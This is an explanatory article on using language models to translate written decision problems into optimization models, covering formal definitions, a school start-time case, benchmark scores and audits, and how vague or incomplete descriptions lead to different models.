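# Autoformulation and the gap between a problem description and what the decision-maker wants

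## How a decision problem becomes an optimization model

Autoformulation is the use of a large language model to turn a written description of a decision problem into a mathematical model that a computer can solve. The problems belong to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with decisions like how much of each product a factory should make, or what time each school in a district should open. Specialists have traditionally done this translation by hand. Since about 2022, researchers and software companies have been trying to automate it, so that the person with the problem (the decision-maker) can describe it in ordinary words and get back a plan. The quality of the plan depends partly on how well the language model translates the description, and partly on how fully the description states what the decision-maker wants.

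### The parts of a model

An optimization model consists of decision variables, an objective and constraints. The decision variables stand for whatever the decision-maker can choose. The objective is a formula that gives every possible choice a score, and the aim is to make that score as small (or as large) as possible. Constraints rule choices out. Astorga, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs*, write the general form as

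$$\text{minimize } f(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\mathbf{x}) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ h_j(\mathbf{x}) = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of decision variables and $f$ is the objective. Each $g_i$ gives an inequality, such as a spending limit, and each $h_j$ gives an equality, such as the rule that every delivery gets exactly one truck. Maximizing profit fits the same form because it is equivalent to minimizing negative profit. The choices that satisfy all the constraints make up the feasible region. The variables, objective and constraints written out for a particular problem are called a formulation.

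A solver is a program, such as the commercial product Gurobi, that takes a formulation written in code and searches the feasible region for the point with the best objective value. For many useful families of models, it can prove that no better point exists. If no point satisfies every constraint, it reports that the formulation is infeasible. Udell (2026), in *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, describes solvers as "extremely reliable" and says the difficulty lies in the modeling.

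A solver works only on the formulation it receives. It cannot detect a missing constraint or an objective that differs from the one the decision-maker cares about, and its proof of optimality is valid even when the model is wrong. Astorga and colleagues point out that solvers can assess optimality and computational efficiency, but judging whether a formulation captures the intended problem remains hard.

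### Ten schools and three start times

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) simplifies a real problem from the San Francisco Unified School District to test how well language models help people reach a decision. Ten schools now open at six different times between 8:00 and 9:30, and the district wants to move each to one of three standard times: 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The student numbers below include only the 5,857 students who rely on the district's transportation. The last column shows the schedule that the researchers' basic model proposes.

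| School | Students | Opens now | Base schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir (pre-kindergarten) | 242 | 9:30 | 9:30 |
| Ortega (pre-kindergarten) | 399 | 9:20 | 9:30 |
| McCoppin (pre-kindergarten) | 225 | 9:20 | 9:30 |
| Transition Training Center | 5 | 8:00 | 7:50 |
| Balboa High | 1,226 | 8:15 | 8:40 |
| Galileo High | 1,851 | 8:00 | 7:50 |
| Everett Middle | 709 | 8:00 | 7:50 |
| Lick Middle | 466 | 8:30 | 8:40 |
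| Cobb Elementary | 136 | 8:40 | 8:40 |
| Lawton K-8 | 598 | 9:30 | 9:30 |

The decision variables are switches. For each school $q$ and each start time $t$, the variable $x_{q,t}$ equals 1 if the school starts at that time and 0 if it does not, which makes thirty switches in all. Nothing so far stops a school from having two start times, or none, so the model needs a constraint:

$$\sum_{t} x_{q,t} = 1 \quad \text{for every school } q$$

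In words, exactly one of each school's three switches is on. Drossman and colleagues make this the only constraint that every schedule must satisfy. Each school then has three options, whatever the other schools do, so the feasible region contains $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ schedules. A computer could check all of them, but a principal could not. With a hundred schools, the number of schedules would have 48 digits.

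To choose among the schedules the model needs an objective, and the district has two concerns. One is the cost of buses. When many students start at the same moment the district needs a bigger fleet, so the researchers use the largest number of students starting together as a stand-in for cost. With $e_q$ for the number of students at school $q$, this peak load is

$$\ell = \max_{t} \sum_{q} e_q \, x_{q,t}$$

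The other concern is disruption to families and staff. Write $h_t$ for the clock time of option $t$ and $o_q$ for the school's current opening time. The change for one school, in minutes, is

$$c_q = \Big| \sum_{t} h_t \, x_{q,t} - o_q \Big|$$

and the district-wide measure is the average of $c_q$ over the ten schools. In the base schedule the busiest slot is 7:50, when Galileo, Everett and the Transition Training Center bring in 2,565 students between them. The average change is 8.5 minutes.

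(A maximum and an absolute value are awkward for solvers that expect linear formulas. Modelers get round this by treating $\ell$ and $c_q$ as extra variables and requiring $\ell$ to be at least the load in each slot, and $c_q$ to be at least the difference in either direction. Minimizing then pushes both down to their true values. So a formulation usually contains variables that stand for nothing the decision-maker chooses.)

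### Weights and constraints

The two measures pull against each other, and a solver needs a single score. The usual device is a weighted sum. The full objective in Drossman and colleagues is

$$\text{minimize} \quad \alpha \, \ell \;+\; \beta \, \frac{1}{10} \sum_{q} c_q \;-\; \sum_{q}\sum_{t} \gamma_{q,t} \, x_{q,t}$$

The weight $\alpha$ represents how much the decision-maker minds a high peak, and $\beta$ how much they mind change. The numbers $\gamma_{q,t}$ represent preferences about particular schools. For example, a parent at Ortega who wants an early start would have a high $\gamma$ for Ortega at 7:50.

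The scores of four schedules, calculated without the $\gamma$ terms, show the effect of the weights. Load is in hundreds of students, as in the researchers' basic model, and a lower score is better.

| Schedule | Peak load | Average change | Score with α = 1, β = 1 | Score with α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,565 | 8.5 min | 34.15 | 59.80 |
| Galileo and Balboa trade places | 2,453 | 11.5 min | 36.03 | 60.56 |
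| Same trade, and Lick moves to 9:30 | 1,987 | 16.5 min | 36.37 | 56.24 |
| Same trade, and Ortega moves to 7:50 | 2,453 | 19.5 min | 44.03 | 68.56 |

With equal weights, the base schedule beats the other 59,048. If the weight on load is doubled, the best schedule is the one that moves Lick, which cuts the peak by 578 students and nearly doubles the average change. Neither answer is more correct, because the choice of weights is a judgment about what matters, and the solver takes it as given. The effect of the weights also depends on the units. If the modeler counted students singly instead of in hundreds, equal weights would select the schedule that moves Lick.

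The schedule that starts Ortega at 7:50 is never optimal under positive weights, because swapping only Galileo and Balboa gives the same peak with less change. A solver returns it only if someone adds a constraint or an objective term that favors it. Drossman and colleagues show one of their systems proposing this schedule after fixing Ortega's start at 7:50.

Such a requirement can enter a model as a hard constraint, which must hold, or as a soft constraint, which may be broken at a penalty. Suppose Everett's principal does not want a 7:50 start. As a hard constraint, this becomes $x_{\text{Everett},\,7{:}50} = 0$. With equal weights, the best remaining schedule then moves Everett to 8:40 and scores 36.87, which is 2.72 worse than the base schedule. As a soft constraint, it becomes a penalty for starting Everett at 7:50. The solver moves the school if the penalty is above 2.72 and leaves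 it at 7:50 if the penalty is below that. Lawless (2026), in *Model Formulation*, describes a meeting scheduler built largely on soft constraints, in which each requirement has an importance score and a preference for Tuesday or Thursday can be overridden by a more important requirement.

Whether "keep disruption low" becomes a weight or a cap can also determine which schedules the model can select. No choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ selects the schedule that trades Galileo and Balboa, even though it seems a sensible compromise. Whenever load has enough weight for that schedule to beat the base schedule, the schedule that moves Lick beats both. Selecting the Galileo-Balboa trade requires a different formulation, for instance one that caps the average change at 12 minutes and then minimizes the peak.

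### How people do it

Astorga and colleagues divide the traditional work into three steps. Someone gathers the requirements, which are usually unstructured and expressed in the trade's own terms. A modeler turns them into variables, an objective and constraints. The modeler or a programmer then writes the result in a language that a solver can read. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same sequence and calls it "iterative and strenuous".

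In practice, according to Drossman and colleagues, decision-makers and experts go back and forth through meetings, prototypes and revisions until the model fits. This iteration is important, but they say it is slow and costs more than many organizations can afford. They also report that an earlier attempt in Boston to reset school start times by optimization failed because the people affected felt shut out. The San Francisco team instead built interactive spreadsheet tools that let principals, parents, administrators and transportation coordinators explore the trade-offs themselves.

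Solving the model, by contrast, now mostly means running software. *IR2Solve* (2026) calls the translation from a real-world description into variables, objective and constraints "a major bottleneck in applied operations research". As an indication of who can do this translation today, Udell cites a 2023 Gurobi report that 81% of the company's commercial users hold advanced degrees.

### Automating the translation

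In autoformulation, a language model carries out the modeling and coding steps. It takes a description, the decision-maker's written account of the problem, and produces a formulation and code for a solver. Astorga and colleagues also define autoformulation formally, in terms of probability distributions over formulations. In the simplest version, single-shot translation, the system receives one message and returns a model without asking questions.

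Drossman and colleagues illustrate the favorable case with a message from Everett's principal. The principal lists ten schools and three permitted times, asks to minimize the peak load and the average change, gives the peak load twice the weight, and forbids a 7:50 start at Everett. Almost every clause has an obvious counterpart in the algebra above. The weights become $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and the ban on a 7:50 start becomes the hard constraint on Everett.

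The research developed around the NL4Opt competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, which aimed to let non-experts use solvers through ordinary language. The organizers wrote 1,101 short word problems in areas such as advertising, investment and transportation, and divided the work into two tasks. In the first, systems labeled the phrases that named variables, limits and objectives. In the second, they received the correct labels and generated the formulation. More than 150 teams registered, and the best entry matched the objectives and constraints written by experts with an accuracy of 0.899. After the competition, Ramamonjison and colleagues gave the problems to ChatGPT without any labels. It scored 0.927 with no special training, though it sometimes invented or omitted constraints. They cautioned that the problems were simpler than real ones.

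Later systems took two main routes. Some put a general-purpose language model in a pipeline. OptiMUS, from Udell's group at Stanford, splits a description into clauses, formulates them one at a time, runs the code and repairs errors, while Chain-of-Experts divides the work among several cooperating language-model agents. Other systems, such as ORLM and LLMOPT, use models trained specifically for the task. ORLM's training data started as 686 industry cases, which GPT-4o expanded into more than 32,000 examples. According to Lawless, only 70 to 75% of these examples were correct. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) surveys more recent work that feeds solver results back into the process. One such system, SIRL, rewards a model during training based on whether its formulations turn out feasible and optimal.

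Scores rose quickly on easy problems and more slowly on harder ones. In results Udell presented in January 2026, GPT-4o solved 47.3% of the NL4Opt problems alone and 86.6% inside OptiMUS, while OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, solved more than 95% unaided. On IndustryOR, which has more realistic industrial problems, o1 solved 44% alone and 46% with OptiMUS. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on problems of increasing size. Accuracy held up much better when the model wrote a formulation for a solver than when it tried to reason its way to the answer in text. The main limit on the solver-based approach was the difficulty of getting the constraints right.

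By 2026 the technique had become a product. In early 2025 Gurobi released an assistant that generates models and code from problem descriptions, and warned of "prompt ambiguity and hidden assumptions". Its successor, Modeler, left beta in October 2026. Modeler asks clarifying questions one at a time and builds up a written specification in business terms before it generates code and tests (Gurobi, 2026).

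Developers have two kinds of user in mind. Astorga and colleagues expect experienced modelers to prototype faster and make fewer coding errors. They expect experts in other fields, who know their hospital or warehouse but not the mathematics, to gain access to tools they could not use before. Modeler's manual names "business users and developers" and says non-experts can drive the specification phase. It also tells users to verify any output independently before relying on it. An experienced modeler can do that by reading the constraints, but a non-expert such as a school principal would mostly have to judge by whether the schedule looks right.

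## The assumption that the text determines the model

When Everett's principal specifies objectives, weights and a ban on a 7:50 start, the message is easy to translate because it is already a model in words. Most people would write something vaguer, so how well autoformulation can work depends on how much of the model a description determines. The usual definition of the task does not address this.

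### The formal definition

Astorga and colleagues start from three spaces: $\mathcal{D}$ contains all possible descriptions, $\mathcal{M}$ all formulations and $\mathcal{C}$ all solver programs. Autoformulation consists of two maps between them:

$$p_\phi : \mathcal{D} \to P(\mathcal{M}) \qquad\qquad p_\psi : \mathcal{M} \to P(\mathcal{C})$$

$P(\cdot)$ is the set of probability distributions over a space. Given a description $d$, the first map assigns a probability $p_\phi(m \mid d)$ to every formulation $m$. Given a formulation, the second assigns a probability to every program $c$. (The subscripts stand for the language model's weights and prompts.) The output is a distribution because a language model can return different formulations for the same text. Multiplying the two gives the whole process:

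$$p_{\phi,\psi}(m, c \mid d) = p_\psi(c \mid m)\; p_\phi(m \mid d)$$

The aim is to find the pair that maximizes a quality measure $Q(m, c; d)$ among those the two maps can produce.

$Q$ depends mainly on correctness, which Astorga and colleagues describe as how accurately the formulation reflects the problem's requirements. Among correct formulations, $Q$ can be higher for those that are faster to solve or come closer to the true optimum.

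These formulas don't include the decision-maker. $Q$ measures quality relative to $d$, so a formulation is good if it fits the text, regardless of what the person who wrote the text had in mind. Astorga and colleagues' system follows this definition closely. It builds formulations piece by piece and rewards a finished one if the solver can solve it to optimality. The size of the reward depends on how well a language model judges the formulation to match $d$.

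Suppose the principal had asked only for a schedule that keeps the buses manageable without changing too much. A formulation that weights load and change equally fits that request, and so does one that gives load double weight, but they lead to different schedules. If $Q$ measures only fit to the text, the two tie. The principal's unstated preference would break the tie, but the definition has no variable for it.

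Other papers define the task similarly. *IR2Solve* describes a map from an unstructured description to a model that a solver can run. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the explicit condition that the input is a "complete" description, including all the required data.

### Three claims in one

Drossman and colleagues object that autoformulation assumes "a close mapping between the text description and the intended formulation". They argue that when a description is "ambiguous, incomplete, or evolving", the method provides no way to discover what the decision-maker wants or to evaluate whether the formulation captures it.

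The intended model is the formulation whose solution would serve what the decision-maker wants, if there is one. The close-mapping assumption is that the description determines this model, apart from differences that change nothing, such as writing $3y + 2x$ for $2x + 3y$. Put another way, if two people send exactly the same text, their intended models are equivalent. The three adjectives in the objection correspond to three separate claims inside the assumption:

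- **The text is complete.** It mentions everything the person cares about and supplies all the data.
- **The text has one reading.** Two careful modelers working from it would arrive at equivalent formulations.
- **The goal stays fixed.** Nothing the person learns along the way, for instance from seeing a proposed schedule, changes what they want.

Each can fail while the others hold. The principal's precise message has one reading, but it could still omit a clash with an after-school program. A request that Everett "shouldn't start too early" mentions the concern but leaves open whether the rule is absolute and which times count as early. And a principal who has written a complete and unambiguous ban on 7:50 may regret it once the solver moves Everett from 8:00 to 8:40, a change of forty minutes. (The line between a gap and an ambiguity isn't always sharp. A missing weight could count as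 either.)

Drossman and colleagues pair the precise message with a more natural one, in which the same principal wants transportation to stay manageable, would like to avoid shaking things up, and reports worry at the school about an earlier start. The optimization agent, a language model with access to a solver, replies with questions about shared bus routes, special constraints and priorities. The principal doesn't know about the routes, but mentions that for Everett's families "later is even better". This remark matters because the basic model measures change as an absolute difference, so moving Everett from 8:00 to 7:50 counts as 10 minutes of disruption and moving it to 8:40 counts as 40, while these families would prefer the later time. The principal's first message mentions the worry about an earlier start but doesn't indicate that a later one would be welcome.

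### The argument step by step

The case against relying on single-shot translation can be set out like this:

1. The system sees only the description $d$.
2. Developers score its output against $d$, or against a reference that somebody made from $d$.
3. So the system can be relied on to return the intended model only if $d$ fixes that model.
4. Many real requests do not fix it.
5. So for many real requests, single-shot translation cannot be relied on, however well it scores.

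The claim that the system sees only $d$ needs a qualification. A language model also has general knowledge from its training, and it uses this to fill gaps. Nobody has to tell it that a factory can't make a negative number of chairs. But this knowledge is the same whoever sends the text. Suppose two people, A and B, send the same description and have intended models $m_A$ and $m_B$ that are not equivalent. The system has a single distribution for both of them, so

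$$p_\phi(m_A \mid d) + p_\phi(m_B \mid d) \le 1$$

Suppose A and B send a system the same text but intend different models. If the system returns A's model 90% of the time, it returns B's at most 10% of the time. With many senders, the best average success rate on that text is the share who intend the most common model. The system can therefore still do well when the assumption is only slightly false. If 99% of the people who would write a given sentence mean the same thing by it, a system can usually guess correctly, and common-sense constraints such as non-negative quantities are presumably like that. There is much less reason to expect such agreement about how many minutes of disruption are worth one fewer bus.

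Scoring against the text matters because it removes the other way information about the person could reach the model. For example, in the reinforcement learning that Zhang and colleagues use, the model receives a reward when its program prints the reference value for a problem. If the text has a gap, the reward teaches the model to fill it the way the writer of the reference did. That may be a sensible default, but it teaches the model nothing about the next user.

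One could reply that the exact model hardly matters if the resulting decision is good. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) provides some support for this. Its benchmark includes fifteen nurse-scheduling problems whose original versions attach numerical weights to requests. The researchers replaced the weights 1, 2, 3 and 100 with phrases running from "slightly prefers" to "far more serious", hid the numbers from every system, and used them for scoring. Although the text did not fix the weights, a language model that simply wrote solver code found an optimal roster in nine of the fifteen cases. In the other six, its roster was one or two penalty points worse than optimal.

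The wording there conveyed the order of the preferences and some idea of their size, which was nearly enough in that case but isn't always. In a small example from Goel and colleagues, a nurse named Alice has Wednesday off and must work at least two eight-hour shifts. She strongly prefers to work Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work Thursday, while her manager wants to keep her hours down. If the model adds up penalties, with a weight of 3 for strong preferences and 1 for slight ones, Alice works only Monday and Tuesday, because eight more hours outweigh one point of penalty. If the model satisfies preferences in strict order and uses hours only to break ties, she works Thursday as well. The harm from an unsettled choice depends on the problem, and a user can't easily judge it from the final schedule alone.

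The remaining premise, that many real requests do not determine the intended model, is empirical. Drossman and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They had language models play school stakeholders with hidden preferences, so they could check whether each stakeholder ended up with its best schedule. Stakeholders did so 17% of the time after a single exchange, even when they tried to share everything relevant at the start, and 65% of the time after a conversation. The study used simulated people and one small problem, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. Interviews with practitioners and experiments on ambiguous descriptions provide more direct evidence. But some of the most telling evidence comes from the benchmarks, whose problems people wrote or selected to have one right answer.

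### How benchmarks build the assumption in

Most autoformulation benchmarks work the same way. Each problem comes with a description and a number, the optimal value that the benchmark's makers consider correct. The language model writes a program, a solver runs it, and the answer counts as right if the resulting value $\hat{z}$ matches the reference value $z^*$. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, require

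$$\frac{|\hat{z} - z^*|}{|z^*| + 1} < 10^{-6}$$

*ConstraintBench* (2026) lists six benchmarks that follow this pattern: NL4Opt, IndustryOR, MAMO, OptMATH, ComplexOR and OptiBench. A matching optimal value does not guarantee a correct formulation. More basically, each text has only one accepted value, so a formulation based on another reasonable reading counts as an error whenever its optimum differs.

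The selection of problems also reinforces this assumption. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, built 561 tasks to test whether language models write formulations that solve quickly. They chose "self-contained" source problems, flagged unclear or incomplete statements for revision or removal, and used a separate step to confirm that each text and its data defined a clear problem. This suits their purpose, since comparing the running times of two programs is useless if they solve different problems. But a collection made this way can't be used to test how a system handles an unclear request.

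Preferences are hard to state exactly, and Goel and colleagues note that they are also scarce in the standard benchmarks, which consist almost entirely of hard constraints. To fill the gap, they wrote 355 problems with soft constraints, but they still fixed a single reference optimum for each. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) excludes from its leaderboard three systems that hold a dialogue with the user, on the grounds that they are not directly comparable with systems that go straight from text to answer.

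On these terms, current models do well. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports results for three frontier models on cleaned versions of the public benchmarks. Goel and colleagues tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, and *OptiAgent* (2026) gives baseline scores for GPT-5.4. All figures below are for models working without a multi-agent framework.

| Model | Reported by | NL4Opt | NLP4LP | ComplexOR | IndustryOR |
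|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | 88.6% | – | – | 71.4% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | 83.7% | – | – | 61.9% |
| Gemini-4-Argon | *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | 83.2% | – | – | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Goel and colleagues | – | 87.2% | 88.9% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | *OptiAgent* | – | 80.5% | 83.3% | – |

Comparisons between rows from different papers are unreliable because research groups use different versions of the same dataset. The datasets can also be small. The cleaned IndustryOR in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* has 42 problems, and the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol is only four problems. According to the same paper, frontier models now score between 83% and 99% on several widely used datasets, so strong models are hard to tell apart. At that level, the quality of the reference answers starts to affect scores as much as the quality of the models.

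### What the audits found

The reference answers were poor. Xiao and colleagues had eleven experts check seven test sets, with at least three confirming each error. They found errors in at least 54% of the problems in IndustryOR, 26% in NL4Opt, 24% in both ComplexOR and the harder part of MAMO, 22% in NLP4LP and 16% in ReSocratic. The rate was below 10% only in the easy part of MAMO. Some problems had contradictory or badly defined statements, and others had a wrong reference answer. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists the same kinds of fault.

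Zhang and colleagues did a second audit, in which operations research faculty and PhD students reviewed three of the harder benchmarks four times over a month. Their breakdown by type is more useful than the totals for judging the close-mapping assumption. A problem can appear in more than one row, and the table omits some smaller categories.

| Fault | IndustryOR | MAMO-Complex | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
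| Any fault | 50% | 51% | 41% |
| Wrong reference answer | 25% | 20% | 6% |
| Missing data | 0% | 7% | 29% |
| Ambiguous text | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| Underspecified text | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Unclear whether quantities must be whole numbers | 4% | 20% | 0% |

A wrong reference answer is a mistake by whoever solved the problem, not evidence against the assumption. The last four rows are evidence against it, because they count problems whose text fails to determine the model. Ignoring overlaps, these rows add up to at most 20% of IndustryOR, 29% of MAMO-Complex and 36% of OptMATH. These rates don't carry over to real requests, because many of the gaps come from the way people and programs generated the datasets, such as a list of costs that breaks off with "and so on". Still, a substantial minority of these short texts don't have a single answer, even though they were written to have one.

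One of the IndustryOR problems is worth working through. A company makes products A and B, with profits of £30 and £10 a unit. It has 40 hours a week, and a unit takes 6 hours for A and 3 for B. It must make at least three times as much B as A. Then comes the storage sentence: A takes up four times as much space as B, and the company can store at most four units of A per week. This could mean that A and B share a space big enough for four units of A, so that $4A + B \le 16$. Or it could mean only that $A \le 4$. The text also doesn't specify whether the company can make fractions of a unit. The maximum profit depends on both choices:

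| | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the storage space | £146.67 | £140 |
| The storage limit applies to A alone | £160 | £150 |

The original reference answer was 146.667. Zhang and colleagues changed it to 160, presenting the problem as an example of confusion between whole and fractional units. But 160 also requires fractions (2⅔ units of A and 8 of B). The two answers come from different readings of the storage sentence. The correction therefore replaced one defensible reading with another, and the same formulation from a language model that assumed shared storage would now be marked wrong instead of right.

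The auditors also repaired the problem texts. One IndustryOR problem stated no objective, so they added one, to minimize pollution. Another asked for minimum cost and maximum coverage at once. Where OptMATH problems lacked data, the team noticed that OpenAI's reasoning models made up plausible numbers while writing the formulation. The team used these numbers to complete the descriptions and then checked the results by hand. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) likewise reports updating questions as well as answers. This is harmless in a benchmark, because the problem has no real decision-maker and any consistent completion will do. But an airline with real routes would want its own costs in the model, and invented ones would be a silent assumption, a gap that the system fills without telling the user.

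It isn't obvious whether these errors raise or lower the scores. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites benchmark error rates of 15 to 54% and concludes that the best published results are "optimistic upper bounds". But when Zhang and colleagues tested the same 20-billion-parameter model with the same procedure, accuracy rose from 40–60% on the original test sets to 70–90% on the cleaned ones. The faulty reference answers had mostly caused good answers to be marked wrong. For these three benchmarks, at least, the old scores understated how well language models translate a clear text.

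Cleaning the datasets hasn't produced agreement, though. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on versions of IndustryOR that three other groups had cleaned. It scored 83% on their own version and 67%, 68% and 70% on the others. On MAMO-Complex, its scores ranged from 66% to 88%. Part of the spread must come from the choice of problems, since some groups deleted faulty ones and others repaired them. The two audits also differ on how many MAMO-Complex problems were originally faulty (at least 24% for Xiao and colleagues, 51% for Zhang and colleagues). The whole-number question, which accounts for 20% of that dataset in the later audit, may explain much of the difference. If so, experts reading the same short texts disagree about whether they need clarifying at all.

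### The defense from scope

Researchers who work on autoformulation can fairly say they never promised to find out what people want. Astorga and colleagues treat requirements gathering as a separate step before formulation, which they leave to domain experts. They expect automation to free those experts to spend more time on it. They also list ambiguous requirements among the sources of uncertainty in the search, although their example, common-sense constraints such as non-negative resources, is a mild one. For future work, they propose involving people in the process and letting the system choose what information to acquire. They call for human oversight and expert validation before anyone uses such a system in a critical application.

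Drossman and colleagues criticize the close-mapping assumption, but they accept that autoformulation can be effective when users describe their problem in precise, near-mathematical terms. They expect such descriptions mainly from people with technical training or some experience of optimization. For an analyst who already knows the model and wants the algebra and code written quickly, the assumption is roughly true, and the benchmark scores are a reasonable guide to how well the tool will perform.

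The defense is weaker for the other users Astorga and colleagues have in mind, domain experts without a background in optimization. A hospital manager may know every requirement of the ward but not which ones the description has to state. Few people would think to specify whether half a unit is acceptable, or whether a storage limit covers one product or two. In the second audit, specialists needed four passes over a month to get fewer than 500 textbook-style problems to the point where each had a single answer they could defend. Writing a complete, unambiguous description therefore takes modeling expertise, and leaving it to the user moves much of the hard work back to the person the tool was meant to help.

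Leaving requirements to an earlier step also doesn't cover goals that change once the person sees a result. Automated translation lets a decision-maker look at the schedule, edit the description and run the system again as often as necessary, which is a real advantage over waiting weeks for a consultant. But the person has to notice what is wrong with the schedule, work out which missing sentence caused it, and write that sentence so that the system interprets it correctly. Xiao and colleagues suggest sharing this work by having the system ask for knowledge or clarification at critical points. They consider it difficult to get the system to ask at the right time because, in their view, language models cannot identify on their own when to involve a human.

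## Descriptions that fit more than one model

Business requests are usually less precise than the short exercises in those audits. *ORPilot* (2026), which presents a modeling tool for business users, allows for descriptions that are "vague, incomplete, or self-contradictory" and warns that modeling from them too early produces models that are "technically correct but practically wrong".

### Four kinds of fault

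Some phrases have two readings. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory with a demand of 1,000 units. The factory may have to deliver exactly that number on time, or it may be free to deliver some of them late. By contrast, a figure of 15,000 available production hours can only be an upper limit. Software can choose one reading before anyone notices the ambiguity. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) describes a preprocessing prompt that removes incorrect constraints, and gives as one example the requirement that production exactly equal demand. Removing it is often sensible, but a supplier with a fixed order would need that constraint.

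Other descriptions leave out a requirement. In another case from Ge and colleagues, a user lists a courier's stops without mentioning whether the courier has to return to the starting point. Suppose there are two deliveries on the depot's street, one 1 km to the west and the other 3 km to the east. A round trip is 8 km in either order. If the courier can go home from the last stop, going west first takes 5 km and going east first takes 7 km. If the model still requires a round trip, the two orders tie, so the solver may return the 7 km one.

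A description can also mention a quantity without specifying it exactly. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that antenna engineers make requests such as a "flat passband", meaning that the antenna should radiate about equally well across its working frequencies. An optimizer needs a formula for flatness, such as the gap between the highest and lowest efficiency in the band, and a limit or weight for it. Often the description leaves the number out. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) point out that someone who asks for the cheapest production plan may not realize that the model needs an overtime cost or a penalty for unmet demand.

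Finally, a description can be clear and complete but wrong. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical production planner who reports the factory's regular capacity but forgets the overtime already on the schedule. The resulting model recommends outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself. Rereading the description won't reveal the mistake unless another sentence conflicts with it.

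These categories overlap, since the 1,000 units could count as an ambiguous phrase or as a missing rule about late deliveries. But each category needs a different remedy. A system can offer a choice of readings for an ambiguous phrase, but it has to detect an omission before it can ask about it, and a misstated fact may have to be checked against company records.

### A bakery with 100 oven hours

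Much can depend on one sentence in a problem description. For example, a bakery has 100 oven hours. A unit of product A takes 1 hour and earns 3, and a unit of product B takes 2 hours and earns 8. The owner adds, "Demand for A is 60."

Suppose the 60 units are a contract, with a penalty of 5 for each missing unit. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the quantities, the bakery should

$$\text{maximize} \quad 3a + 8b - 5\max(0,\, 60-a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + 2b \le 100$$

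Up to the sixtieth unit, an hour spent on A earns 3 and avoids a penalty of 5, so it is worth 8, while an hour spent on B is worth 4. The bakery should therefore fill the contract first and use the other 40 hours for B. That gives 60 A and 20 B, which earn 180 + 160 = 340.

Now suppose 60 is the most that customers will buy. The constraint $a \le 60$ replaces the penalty. An hour of A is then worth only 3, so the best plan is 50 B and no A, which earns 400.

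| Plan | Earnings if 60 is a contract | Earnings if 60 is a sales ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 A and 20 B | 340 | 340 |
| 50 B | 100 | 400 |
| 48 A and 26 B | 292 | 352 |

The bakery loses 240 if the system wrongly assumes a ceiling and 60 if it wrongly assumes a contract, so the most likely reading isn't always the best one to plan for. If $p$ is the probability of a contract, planning for the ceiling loses $240p$ on average and planning for the contract loses $60(1-p)$. These losses are equal at $p = 0.2$. At $p = 0.3$, a system that assumes a ceiling is right 70% of the time and costs the bakery 72 on average, while one that assumes a contract is right 30% of the time and costs it 42. A benchmark that counts correct answers would rank the first system higher.

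The last row of the table is a hedge that loses 48 whichever reading is true. This limits the worst case, but on average the hedge never beats the better of the two guesses. Asking the owner would avoid the loss.

### When a description settles the structure

Ge and colleagues define a test for whether a description is ready for modeling. Let $\mathcal{B}(d)$ be the set of plausible ways to fill the gaps in a description $d$, and let $\phi(d, c)$ be the structure of the model that results from filling them in way $c$: its variables, objective and constraints. The description is formulation-complete if

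$$\big|\{\phi(d,c) : c \in \mathcal{B}(d)\}\big| = 1$$

The condition is that every plausible way of filling the gaps in a description gives the same model structure. The bakery owner's description fails this condition because one reading adds a penalty to the objective and the other adds a constraint.

The test concerns structure only. In OR-Clarify, the benchmark that Ge and colleagues built around this definition, the descriptions keep their numbers and omit only rules, objectives and assumptions. So a description can pass the test and still leave the decision open. Suppose the bakery owner mentions a contract with a penalty for each missing unit but forgets the amount. The model's structure is settled, but the bakery should make 60 A if the penalty is above 1 per unit and no A if it is below 1. A description can also fail the test when the missing information wouldn't change the best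 plan. If the contract had to be met in full, the model would need the hard constraint $a \ge 60$ instead of a penalty term, but the best plan would still be 60 A and 20 B, the same as with a penalty above 1.

*SAILOR* covers the complementary case, where the structure is supposed to be settled but numbers are missing. Sadeghi and colleagues took problems from seven benchmarks and used a language model to replace the most influential numbers with phrases like "a certain rate". Their system then wrote a model from the vague text, identified the numbers it had made up, and asked about them. A simulated user always answered with the exact hidden value. Across 1,723 problems, the system asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions, depending on the dataset, and its final optimal value matched the reference in 27.0% to 87.6% of cases.

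The user's answers were perfect, so vague replies can't explain the misses. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the quality of the initial translation. Using a weaker language model for that step lowered agreement by 28 to 55 percentage points on the datasets they report. Correct numbers don't help much if the structure around them is wrong, and this system couldn't repair the structure by asking questions.

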